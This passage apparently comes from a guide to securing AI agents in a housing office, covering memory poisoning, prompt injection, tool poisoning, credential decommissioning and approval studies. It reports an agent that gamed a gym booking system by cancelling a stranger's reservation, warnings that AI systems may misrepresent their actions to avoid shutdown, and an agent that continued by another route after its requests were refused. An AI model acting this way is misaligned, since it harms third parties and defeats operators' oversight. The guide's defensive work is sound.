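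A simple provenance record would also misattribute prompts from Microsoft's "Summarize" links to the user, because they reach the assistant as if the user had typed them. The harness should label prompts that arrive through a link as outside text and ask the user before saving anything from them.

Expiry limits the damage from entries that nobody checks. If entries lapse after 30 days, the bad entry in the earlier example reaches 100 sessions rather than 300. Dong and colleagues note that expiry does not stop an attacker who plants an entry shortly before the victim asks. It also deletes good notes, though it would delete fewer if different entries had different lifetimes. A rule should lapse on the date when somebody must confirm it, such as 1 April for the income limit, while a preference for large print could last a year. Only a fresh confirmation should extend an entry's life, because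 if retrieval also extended it, the bad entries that the agent uses most would never expire.

### How much usefulness to give up

Some defences against memory pollution store so little that the agent's memory is almost useless. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry a trust score, based partly on a model's judgement, and stored only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of which were poisoned. All 82 had perfect scores, so a later filter on the same scores would have removed none of them. The scores reflected the model's confidence, which is a poor guide to whether an entry is safe.

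*MemPoison* reports a better compromise. Cleaning entries cut corrupted answers to 27% overall, and agents with clean memory still answered 93% of questions correctly. But the rate of corrupted answers ranged from 8% at the lowest of three attack levels to 37% at the highest, so the method handled the hardest attacks much worse than the average suggests. Torres and colleagues combined a policy on what the agent saves, set at one of three levels of strictness, with a screen on the entries it retrieves. They found that this sharply reduced successful attacks while barely impairing the agent's work.

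Attack success alone is a misleading way to compare such defences. *Utility Under Attack* points out that this measure cannot distinguish a memory that resisted an attack from one that the attack made useless, and that it omits how much a defence reduces performance when nobody is attacking. An office should therefore run the same tasks with memory off, with a clean memory and with a memory containing some planted false entries. If the agent works almost as well with memory off, the office has little reason to accept the risk of using it.

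The housing agent may well need no memory of its own, since a contact preference could be a field in the case record, where staff can see and correct it. A personal assistant that has to learn its user's projects over several months cannot give up as much memory, so it should have fewer permissions, particularly for sending data outside.

### Cleaning a store when nobody knows when it went wrong

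A snapshot is a saved copy of the whole store, and rollback means returning to an earlier snapshot. Rollback is useful only if the office keeps snapshots for long enough. If it reviews the store every three months but keeps snapshots for 30 days, a bad entry could be in every surviving snapshot before anyone finds it. The office should keep some snapshots for longer than the longest gap between reviews, in a place the agent cannot write to.

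When someone finds a bad entry, the office should first turn off memory, so that the agent neither reads nor writes it, and keep a copy for investigation. If the entry has no date, an investigator can use the snapshots to find when it first appeared. The investigator checks the middle snapshot for the entry, then the middle of whichever half must contain its first appearance, and so on. With 90 daily snapshots, this takes at most seven checks. The investigator should search for the claim rather than the exact wording, since the memory system may have merged or reworded the original entry.

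This gives a date only for the entry that somebody noticed. The attacker may have planted others earlier, so a snapshot from the day before may not be clean. Rolling back also discards every good entry saved since. If the office knows how the bad entry got in, it can use the provenance records to remove everything from that source, then everything the agent wrote in sessions that retrieved those entries. In the earlier example, the second step would remove the 30 copies.

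If the office has neither provenance records nor a snapshot it has reason to trust, it is safer to rebuild the memory. The office starts with an empty store and restores only what it can verify, such as policies from the official documents and preferences that residents confirm again. Everything else stays in quarantine, where staff can inspect it but the agent cannot retrieve it. Rebuilding a large store is slow. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) instead proposes gradually weakening suspicious entries and reinforcing sound ones, because poisoned and harmless knowledge are often too entangled to separate cleanly. This might suit an assistant that remembers writing styles, but it does not suit bank account numbers or medical records, because the agent could act on a false entry before it has faded.

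The office also has to remove the source of the bad entry, along with any copies in search indexes and other agents' notes. If the false email is still in the mailbox or the hostile page is still in the document store, the agent may read it again and save the same claim. Before turning memory back on, staff should repeat the queries that used to retrieve the bad entry.

Cleaning the store does not undo what the agent did before the cleanup. The harness should log which entries it retrieved in each session, so that staff can find the 300 affected sessions and check the replies. Without this log, they would have to check all 6,000 sessions from those three months or leave some residents with wrong information about their applications.

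## Decommissioning: accounts, permissions and agents that outlast one another

Decommissioning has to cover an agent's accounts, credentials, permissions, schedules and stored data, including its memory, as well as the agent itself, because any of these can remain after an organisation stops using the agent. If the agent stops but its access continues, an attacker or another agent may find the orphaned credentials. If the access ends while the agent keeps running, the agent may fail without anyone noticing or carry on with somebody else's access.

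Both failures can happen easily because different people often manage the agent and its account. The housing team might switch off its agent after buying a new one and never tell the IT department. The IT department might close an account that looks unused, without knowing that an agent uses it at the end of each quarter.

### Access that outlasts the agent

Suppose the housing office retires its agent on 1 March, and an administrator disables the service account at 09:00. The agent still has three credentials: an access token valid for another hour, a refresh token valid for 90 days, and a non-expiring API key for a postcode service. Disabling the account affects each of them differently.

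The access token is self-contained and carries its permissions and expiry time under the issuer's digital signature. The case database checks the signature and the time without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but the check cannot detect that the account closed at 09:00, so the database accepts the token until it expires at 10:00.

When an access token expires, the harness sends the refresh token to the issuer and receives a new access token. The issuer can check then whether the account is still active, but some systems treat the refresh token as a separate grant that someone has to revoke. In such a system, anyone with the refresh token could keep getting one-hour access tokens until 30 May. Some issuers also supply a new refresh token at each exchange, and if the 90 days restart each time, access can continue indefinitely.

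The API key belongs to the postcode supplier's system, which probably has no connection to the office's directory of accounts. The key works until somebody cancels it with the supplier.

| Credential | If the administrator only disables the account | What ends it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| The account's own sign-in | Stops at 09:00 | Nothing more needed |
| Self-contained access token | Works until 10:00 | A block list that the database consults |
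| Refresh token | May work until 30 May or longer | Revocation at the issuer |
| API key | Works indefinitely | Cancellation at the supplier |

In the hour before 10:00, a program that looks up one record per second could copy 3,600 records. With tokens that last five minutes, it could copy at most 300. But a working agent would then need 288 new tokens a day instead of 24, and a fault at the issuer would stop it within minutes. The database could instead check every token it receives with the issuer, which makes revocation immediate but adds a step to every lookup. ASD's ACSC and its partners favour this stricter approach, with a central service that verifies identity and permission for each request. The extra delay seems worth accepting for personal records.

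Short-lived agents can leave many credentials behind. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST observe that organisations commonly run such agents but do not always realise that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived. If an office starts a new agent each morning to sort the post, and gives each one a 90-day refresh token, it will eventually have 90 valid refresh tokens for one working agent.

Fisher and Galluzzo also recommend tokens that work only with one named service, and point to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. DPoP does not stop a forgotten agent that still has both the token and the key.

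API keys are the most dangerous credentials to leave behind because they often give access to everything a service offers and can't be restricted to certain actions. A leftover key may therefore permit far more than the agent ever used it for.

### Agents that outlast their accounts

If the IT department closes the account but nobody switches off the agent, emails still trigger it and each lookup returns an access error. A well-designed harness would stop and alert a person. A poorly designed one might mark the email as read and then drop the task, so the resident never gets an answer. Or it might pass the error to the model, which could write a plausible reply without having seen the record. The office might learn of the problem only when residents complain.

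Closing an agent's account doesn't remove its goal, so the agent may turn to an orphaned credential, as Fisher and Galluzzo warn. It might also still have an employee's login, a key shared with another agent, or a sub-agent's token. If it used one of these, the log would attribute its actions to the wrong person or program.

Sub-agents need particular attention because, as ASD's ACSC and its partners warn, operators cannot always see which ones an agent has started or the chain of delegations behind them. A sub-agent that received its own one-hour token at 08:55 could keep working until 09:55, even if the administrator stopped its parent at 09:00. The agencies want every delegation to have an expiry timer and a record of who granted it. With that record, an administrator can trace everything the retired agent delegated.

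An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's own account is harder to retire. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that such an agent can impersonate the user and has all the user's access. The office cannot close the account without locking out the employee, so it has to remove the agent, end its sessions and replace any password or key the agent could have stored. When the employee leaves, closing the account may break a process that colleagues rely on, while a refresh token or API key that the employee set up for the agent may keep working.

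Cached authorisation is a less visible form of the same failure. In the Five Eyes agencies' customer support scenario, an attacker who had compromised the scheduling component could reach account functions because the agent still relied on permission decisions it had saved at start-up.

The agencies wrote this scenario about insecure design, but a cached permission decision can also defeat decommissioning. If the support agent checked its permissions when it started on 1 February and an administrator removes them on 1 March, the directory will show that the agent has no access, but the agent can keep using the saved "allow" until it restarts, which could be months later. Unlike an access token, a saved decision may have no expiry time.

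Checking permission at every request closes this gap only if the check happens outside the agent, because the agent's own harness may reuse the same saved answer. The billing system should therefore query the central service itself. For low-risk actions, such as reading public opening hours, it could save the answer for a few minutes to reduce the load.

### What the office has to find

An agent accumulates connections while in use, and few of them appear in its service account, so the person retiring it has to look for them in several places.

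| What to find | Where to look | What can happen if it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Service accounts | Account directories, including those of outside services | Someone issues new credentials for a dormant account |
| Access tokens, refresh tokens and delegated permissions | The issuer's list of grants; each user's list of connected applications | The holder continues to read mail or records |
| API keys | Suppliers' administration pages, configuration files, scripts and logs | Anyone who finds a copy can use the service |
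| Triggers and schedules | Mail rules, timers, and web addresses that start the agent | The agent starts again, or incoming work disappears |
| Sub-agents | The record of delegations and the list of running programs | They continue with their own tokens |
| Tool registrations | MCP servers and lists of approved tools | A server still accepts calls in the agent's name |
| Memory and stored data | The main store, search indexes, snapshots and shared notes | Personal data, secrets or false entries remain available |
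| Agents that trust it | Their instructions, approved contacts and message logs | They accept an impostor or wait for replies that never come |

The last row is probably the easiest to overlook, because the evidence is in other systems. In the procurement scenario, the other agents would still trust the procurement agent after it was retired. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn of attackers who publish malicious agents under legitimate names, and a retired agent's name would be an attractive choice. The office should remove the name from other agents' lists of trusted contacts and prevent anyone from registering it again.

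Copied keys are also hard to find, because they may be in configuration files, logs or programmers' notes. Deleting the agent does not cancel a key that someone pasted into its setup instructions.

The registry of agents that ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend makes the search much easier, provided staff compare it, agent by agent, with the agents that are actually running. The totals could match even if the lists differed, for example if four of 40 registered agents had stopped and four unregistered ones had started.

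If someone deletes a retired agent's entry but leaves its key active, comparing names still misses the agent because it appears on neither list. The office therefore needs a third list, of working credentials.

| In the registry | Running | Working credentials | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal operation |
| Yes | No | Yes | A paused agent, or a retired one with leftover access |
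| Yes | Yes | No | An agent that is failing silently or using borrowed access |
| No | Yes | Yes | An agent that nobody approved, or one that somebody removed from the registry too early |
| No | Yes | No | A leftover agent that may be using borrowed or cached access |
| No | No | Yes | An orphaned credential |

The agencies recommend refusing access to any agent or key missing from the registry. This would make most orphaned credentials harmless within the organisation, but an outside supplier will not check the housing office's registry before accepting an API key. Fisher and Galluzzo note that agents on employees' own computers are difficult to manage centrally, so the registry may also be incomplete. The office should also ask its main suppliers for a list of active keys and compare it with the registry.

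Each entry needs an owner and a review date. When an owner leaves, the agent becomes orphaned even if its account and tools still work, because nobody is responsible for deciding when to retire it. The office can have credentials lapse automatically unless the owner renews them at each review. A forgotten renewal could briefly interrupt a useful agent, but that is usually easier to deal with than access nobody knows about, and the system should send warnings before credentials lapse.

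### What official guidance says about the end of an agent's life

The best practices from ASD's ACSC and its partners end at operation, with no step for retiring an agent. Their access recommendations would make much of a retired agent's access expire automatically, but an operator who followed them could still forget the mail trigger, the memory store or the agents waiting for replies. SecurityWeek reported that an earlier Five Eyes guide to deploying AI systems did include planning for the secure deletion of components.

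The controls in Singapore's agent addendum end at the operations and maintenance phase. According to Global Compliance News, CSA's 2024 Companion Guide to its general guidelines has a checklist for each phase of an AI system's life, including end of life. The end-of-life duty covers the disposal of training data and models.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) similarly emphasises the disposal of data and models, which Principle 13 covers under "secure end of life", one of the code's five phases. Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier* summarises the duty as securely deleting a decommissioned system's relevant data and configuration, with the involvement of the people who control that data. The NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* lists the same principle in ETSI's technical specification TS 104 223, which preceded the European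 standard EN 304 223.

*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), from Ireland's NCSC-IE, broadly follows the EN 304 223 standard and adapts it for public bodies. Under the last of the guide's seven principles, which covers end of life, public bodies should retire artefacts safely and document that they have met their compliance obligations. The documentation is a useful addition because a later administrator may need to know whether someone actually cancelled an old key.

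These duties suit an organisation that has trained a model and must dispose of it. The housing office rents its model and has no training data. Its main leftovers are an account, some tokens, a mail rule and a memory store. It could delete all its data, as Principle 13 requires, and still leave a working API key. An office should therefore use the end-of-life guidance for data and the Five Eyes recommendations for access.

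The British code also requires organisations to keep an inventory of their assets and how they depend on one another, which would help in finding the agents that trust a retired one. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, so a retired agent, which has no function, should have none. The code is voluntary, so these requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

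An office that deletes an agent's configuration first could lose its only complete record of the tools, keys and schedules it still needs to cancel.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has examined agents' credentials in more detail, although much of its work is unfinished. In February, the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked organisations how they should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. These questions were still open at that point, before NIST published its blog posts and ten tenets.

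If an agent has a fixed identity, an investigator can easily follow its actions over several months, but somebody has to remember to retire the identity. A temporary identity that lasts for one task expires by itself, but the log may then contain thousands of names. An office could give the agent a permanent name for record-keeping and a separate temporary credential for each task. The name would confer no access, so it could safely remain in old logs.

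Giving each agent its own credentials also lets an administrator cancel one agent without affecting its user or other agents. If three agents share an API key, revoking it stops all three. To cancel only one, the office first has to give the other two their own keys, and a busy office may never do that.

The concept paper lists several existing standards that might support such an arrangement. Two of them deal with different parts of the problem:

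- **SCIM**, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, automates the creation, updating and removal of identities across many systems. When an administrator retires an agent in the central directory, SCIM can pass that change to each connected application.
- **SPIFFE**, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, issues cryptographic identities to running programs. A short-lived identity can expire soon after the program stops renewing it.

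Booth and colleagues note that SCIM does not itself handle authentication or authorisation. Removing an identity through SCIM may therefore leave a self-contained token working until it expires, as in the 09:00 example. SPIFFE avoids some leftover credentials but does not turn off a schedule that restarts the program. Neither standard covers all of decommissioning, so an organisation needs to test the combination it uses.

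The planned project also covers only agents within organisations, where an administrator can see both the agent and the systems it uses, and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. A bank's customers, for example, might let their own assistants sign in for them, and the bank could not add those assistants to its registry or know when a customer had stopped using one. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that identifying agents is harder in such cases, especially when customers share their passwords.

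NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project and has released a summary of the comments it received. On the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE promises further resources and reviews of feedback on a rolling basis. Fisher and Galluzzo also point readers to NISTIR 8587, a draft NIST report on protecting tokens. Organisations can use short-lived tokens with narrow permissions before NIST completes its practice guide, since the necessary standards already exist.

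### The stolen Drift tokens

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker used stolen access tokens for the Drift integration to export data from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. Drift is a chat agent for company websites, owned by the software company Salesloft. The companies had connected it to Salesforce, the service where they kept their sales and support records.

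The attacker then searched the exported data for more credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud service. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. This cut off the attacker's access through Drift but could not cancel the other credentials in the exported data, which customers had to find and replace themselves.

This theft shows that a token can work for whoever has it, without the customer's password or any mistake by the customer's staff that month. A company that had stopped using Drift but left the connection authorised could have faced the same risk, with less reason to watch for unusual activity. The theft was from a working integration, so it is not evidence of how often organisations fail to retire agents.

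When an office stops using an agent bought from a vendor, it should therefore revoke the connection in its own systems rather than rely on the vendor to delete the tokens. It should also ask the vendor to confirm what data and credentials remain, including in backups. Before archiving the agent's memory and logs, staff should search them for keys and passwords and cancel any they find.

### A retirement procedure

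A planned retirement should normally stop new work first, then the agent, and then its access. Closing the account first would cause tasks in progress to fail and might lead the agent to look for another route. The housing office could proceed as follows on 1 March:

1. **List everything.** In the weeks before, the agent's owner fills in the table of items to find. Staff check at least three months of logs, so that they do not miss a task that runs once a quarter.
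2. **Move the work.** The office assigns the inbox to staff or to a new agent. Owners of dependent agents remove their connections, and any agent that shares a key with the old one receives its own.
3. **Turn off triggers and schedules.** At 08:30, new emails stop reaching the agent. Tasks already under way can finish, and staff take over any that cannot.
4. **Stop the agent and its sub-agents.** At 08:50, an administrator ends the programs and checks that none has restarted.
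5. **Revoke the access.** At 09:00, the administrator revokes the refresh token, any delegated permissions and the API key, then disables the service account. The access token goes on the database's block list, or the office waits until it expires at 10:00.
6. **Remove cached permissions and trust.** The administrator clears saved permission decisions, removes the agent from tool servers and other agents' lists of contacts, and reserves its name.
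7. **Test the result.** After 10:00, the administrator tries each old credential with the service that used to accept it. Every attempt should fail.
8. **Watch for further activity.** The account stays disabled, and any attempt to use it or an old credential raises an alert.
9. **Dispose of the data.** Staff delete memory, search indexes and configuration that the office no longer needs. They keep logs and the completed list for as long as the office's retention rules require.
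10. **Record the retirement.** The registry entry remains, marked as retired, with the date, the test results and the name of the person who approved them.

In step 4, a message from the agent that it has stopped is not sufficient evidence. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that some AI systems can misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. More simply, the model may generate a confirmation that it has stopped while the harness keeps running. The administrator should check the list of running programs and the logs of the services the agent used.

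In step 5, revoking only the access token would achieve little, because anyone with the refresh token could immediately use it to get a new access token. The administrator should revoke the refresh token first and then deal with the access tokens already issued.

The watching period should be longer than the longest interval between the agent's tasks. If the agent produced a quarterly report, a week without activity would prove little. The office could keep the alerts until the end of June, which covers the next quarterly run and the refresh token's original 90-day life. A failed sign-in during that time might come from an attacker or a forgotten script, and both deserve investigation. Keeping the account disabled, rather than deleting it at once, also preserves the link between its name and the old logs.

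The order changes if the office believes an attacker controls the agent. The administrator should then revoke access immediately, block the remaining access tokens and stop the programs, even if some tasks end halfway. Before deleting the memory and logs, staff should save a copy for investigators. Staff can use the log of completed steps to find residents who received only part of a service, such as someone whose record lists a letter that never went out.

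An organisation that starts hundreds of short-lived agents each day cannot follow this procedure by hand. It needs software that creates each agent's credentials with an expiry time, cancels them when the task ends and reports anything left over. Staff can then handle the exceptions. They can also regularly test a sample of expired credentials, because a fault in the software could leave the same key active for every agent it creates.

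## Testing the agent and deciding whether it may run

Before deploying an agent, an organisation should include the plan for retiring it in the threat model, alongside the other four risks. The organisation then has to test whether its controls work, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### A worked threat model

In this invented example, the housing office wants a more capable correspondence agent that reads emails to the public inbox, looks up the sender's case, updates the record and replies. The agent keeps notes between sessions, checks postcodes with an outside tool and has its own service account. The inbox receives about 2,000 emails a month.

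Each score lists impact and then likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5 as on Singapore's scale. The "Score" column shows the risk before controls, and each residual risk entry starts with the score after controls.

| Risk | Route | Effect | Score | Control | Residual risk | Owner | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A stranger's email leads the model to call the update tool | Another resident loses her place in the queue | 4, 4 | The tool accepts only the sender's own case; a caseworker approves withdrawals and address changes | 4, 2: an attacker controls the resident's mailbox and the caseworker misses it | Head of housing | Testers sent the tool 50 harmful calls by hand, and it refused them all |
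| Context overflow | A long thread pushes out the office's rules, or a flood of emails uses up the budget | The agent records missing documents as received, or residents get no reply | 3, 4 | One session per email, pinned rules, a daily limit with the excess going to staff | 3, 2: staff cannot clear the queue in a long flood | IT service manager | With the window nearly full, the log showed the rules at every update; a test flood reached staff |
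| Tool poisoning | The postcode supplier changes the tool's description or replies | The agent saves a wrong address and a private letter goes to a stranger | 4, 3 | The office's own description, a hash check, and no replies except "valid" or "invalid" | 4, 1: a false "valid" lets a typing error through | Security officer | The harness blocked an altered copy of the tool and discarded a reply with extra text |
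| Memory pollution | The agent saves a false claim from an email, or a rule that later changes | Residents get wrong advice for months | 3, 4 | Notes hold only fixed choices, belong to one case and expire | 2, 2: one resident's contact preference is wrong | Casework manager | Testers sent 100 emails with planted claims and found none in the store |
| Decommissioning | An account, refresh token or mail rule outlasts the agent | Someone with an old credential reads or changes cases | 4, 3 | Expiring credentials, a monthly check against the registry, the retirement procedure | 4, 1: a copied key still works at a supplier | Identity administrator | Staff retired a test copy of the agent, and every old credential failed |

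To simulate a successful prompt injection, the testers wrote the harmful calls themselves and sent them straight to the update tool instead of trying to trick the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends a similar check, in which testers follow the path from untrusted text to the affected system and confirm that an independent limit contains the result.

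Such a test can give strong evidence because ordinary software treats the same call the same way each time. Fifty well-chosen calls can cover most ways of naming the wrong case, whereas 50 hostile emails cover a tiny share of the possible wordings. The testers should also look for other ways to change the same record, such as a second tool that can write to it.

The memory controls lower the impact as well as the likelihood, because a wrong contact preference does less harm than a false housing rule. The injection controls leave the impact at 4, so accepting that risk means accepting a small chance of serious harm to a resident. The head of housing, who answers for such harm, can make that decision, but an IT supplier can't.

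### What test results can support

Suppose each hostile email has a 1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that 300 emails all fail is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The office therefore has about a 95% chance of at least one successful attack, and on average three would succeed.

Now suppose the testers send 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, the testers look for the rate *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

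(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 1%

The upper bound is therefore about 1% at 95% confidence. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials. An agent with a perfect score in 300 trials could still have the 1% rate in the first calculation, and at that rate the next 300 hostile emails would probably include a successful one. The office would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%. Even at that rate, 300 hostile emails would have a 26% chance of producing at least one success.

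Both calculations assume that future attacks resemble the test attacks and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who adapts breaks both assumptions. For example, if 1% of wordings always work on the agent and the rest never do, a tester who picks wordings at random measures a 1% success rate. An attacker who starts at random needs 100 emails on average to find a wording that works, but can then reuse it. If the hundredth email succeeds, the next 200 can all succeed too, whereas the simple calculation predicted two successes.

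An attacker who learns from each refusal, or practises on another copy of the model, may need far fewer than 100 emails. CAISI raised the success rate from 11% to 81% with new attacks, which shows how much adapting can help an attacker. If none of 300 old attacks succeeds, that result limits the likely success rate only for similar attacks.

A large number of attempts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the company's models in auto mode, where an automated check reviews each tool call. If the 720 trials were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs, which ran the tests, repeated 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent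 trials, and the upper bound is about 4%.

Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks to Claude Opus 4.7, which it did not test, so the attacks did not adapt to their targets. Without the automated check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much protection the check adds against injection.

ASD's ACSC and its partners are more pessimistic about testing in general. Results can change with small differences in wording, and test conditions only partly match real use. The agencies conclude that these problems make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and recommend varying its timing, the available tools and the presence of other agents. The housing office could mix some test emails about fictional cases into its ordinary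 mail. A limit in the update tool works the same way even if the model behaves differently under test, which is another reason to test limits directly.

### The agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list

None of the five rows covers an agent that causes harm while trying to do what its user asked. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described such a case on 11 August 2026, a day after ABC News reported it.

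Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* relays ABC's report that a man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to get him into a morning class at his gym. The agent used a flaw in the booking software to reserve classes months ahead, which the gym does not allow. It also found that the software let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed the person at the top of the waiting list, moving Andrew from fourth place to third. He asked the agent to undo the change, but it could not put the other person back. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Andrew had asked the agent to move him up the list, so it did what he literally asked.

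The directorate calls this specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets an objective but conflicts with the user's intention. The agent described the cancellation as a test in its message, but a test in a live system is a real action and may be irreversible. The technical cause is less certain than the outcome because the published accounts all depend on ABC's report, and neither Anthropic, which Engadget names as the company behind the agent, nor the software's developer had responded to requests for comment.

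An injection filter would have had nothing to detect, because nobody sent hostile text. Engadget reasonably asks what Andrew should have done differently, since few people would think to forbid hacking when they ask for a gym class. No list of forbidden actions could cover every shortcut. A tool that could make only one booking, and only within the gym's normal booking period, would have prevented both actions even if nobody had foreseen them.

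The housing office needs a sixth row for this kind of harm. If a manager tells the agent to reduce open cases, it might close applications still waiting for documents, and a family could lose its place. The control is an update tool that cannot close cases, and testers can check it by hand as they did for injection. The office also runs online services that residents' own agents may use. The directorate advises providers to expect agents to find and exploit flaws quickly, so a page for booking property viewings should let people cancel only their own bookings.

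### Human approval and its limits

The directorate also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when the agent deals with outside services or other users. This can work, but the reviewer will miss some harmful actions, just as a filter does.

NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo warn of consent fatigue and compare it to attacks on login approvals, in which attackers send a victim repeated notifications until the victim accepts. Reflexive approval also weakens accountability, because the log shows that a person agreed to an action they may barely have read.

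Experiments support the warning. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

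Anthropic used these results to justify making its own product's check the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, and people protecting their own systems might be more careful. But the company's usage data shows a similar habit, with people approving 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the agent's plans, however. Some of those rejections probably concerned the approach rather than safety, but people seem to look harder at one plan than at dozens of separate commands.

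What the approval screen shows also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the request is harmful because of the rows the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

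They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests, and gave each volunteer one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
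| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but after adjustment the difference from the plain log ranged from 20 percentage points better to 4 worse. Even with the best screen, the volunteers let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Reviewers in real use are probably less alert than these volunteers, because harmful requests are much rarer there than one in two.

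People also approve unnecessary actions when there is no attack. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the seven. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group let through 60% of them, mainly because it chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came up for approval.

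Some of these actions were arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third of the people who decided on every action let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, though nobody had asked it to. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control. The Frontier Model Forum worries that some forms of approval create an "illusion of oversight", and Yan's results suggest that asking users whether they feel in control would not reveal such an illusion.

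Many users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

### Choosing which actions need approval

If staff had to approve every reply and update, the housing office would get about 4,000 prompts a month, or 200 each working day. At 33 seconds each, reviewing them would take 37 hours a month, and reviewers would pass the 50-prompt mark every morning. If only address changes and withdrawals needed approval, and they arose in 3% of emails, there would be 60 prompts a month. A caseworker could spend five minutes on each, or five hours a month in total.

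The Five Eyes agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. For the housing office, a sensible list would cover any action that is hard to reverse, affects someone other than the sender or changes a person's legal position. The harness has to enforce the list, because an agent could avoid approval if it were able to classify a withdrawal as routine.

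When a person refuses an agent's tool call, the harness should block the outcome as well as the call. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several permission requests and the agent continued with another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had intended. If a caseworker rejects an address change, the harness should prevent any change to that address until a person lifts the block.

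For each request, the caseworker should see the old and new addresses, the email that prompted the request, and a statement that future letters will go to the new address. The harness should take these facts from the records rather than from the model, and cancel the approval if any detail changes after the caseworker approves the request. Managers can measure how well this works by adding a few false requests for fictional cases each month and recording in the evidence column how many the caseworkers catch.

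An automated check like Anthropic's could replace human approval for routine actions, since it does not tire. But Anthropic's check missed one dangerous command in nine, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI advises against relying on an advisory check alone to stop an action that must never happen automatically.

### Phased deployment

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving an agent more access and autonomy in stages, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. The housing office could set its stages like this:

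| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage | What sends it back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies for staff to send | Staff check 300 drafts and find no serious error | Already the lowest stage |
| 2 | Send acknowledgements and status replies | No disclosures in two months; staff can stop the agent within five minutes | A disclosure or a failed stop |
| 3 | Save contact preferences | Testers fail to plant false notes or reach another resident's notes | A note appears in the wrong case |
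| 4 | Prepare address changes and withdrawals for approval | Highest stage | Caseworkers catch fewer than nine in ten false requests |

At each stage, the office should change the account's permissions as well as the agent's instructions. In stage 1, for example, the account should be unable to send email.

The statistics are more reliable for ordinary errors than for attacks, because next month's ordinary emails will probably resemble this month's. After 300 drafts without a serious error, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 20 serious errors in a month of 2,000 replies. If that is too many, staff could check 1,500 drafts, and finding no serious errors would lower the upper bound to about four a month. A first stage without incidents is much weaker evidence about attacks, since a stranger has little reason to attack an agent that cannot act.

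OpenAI also recommends practising incident response before giving an agent broad autonomy, for example by simulating an attempt to send out sensitive data. The office should practise both stopping the agent and revoking its access.

### The dispute over low-risk use

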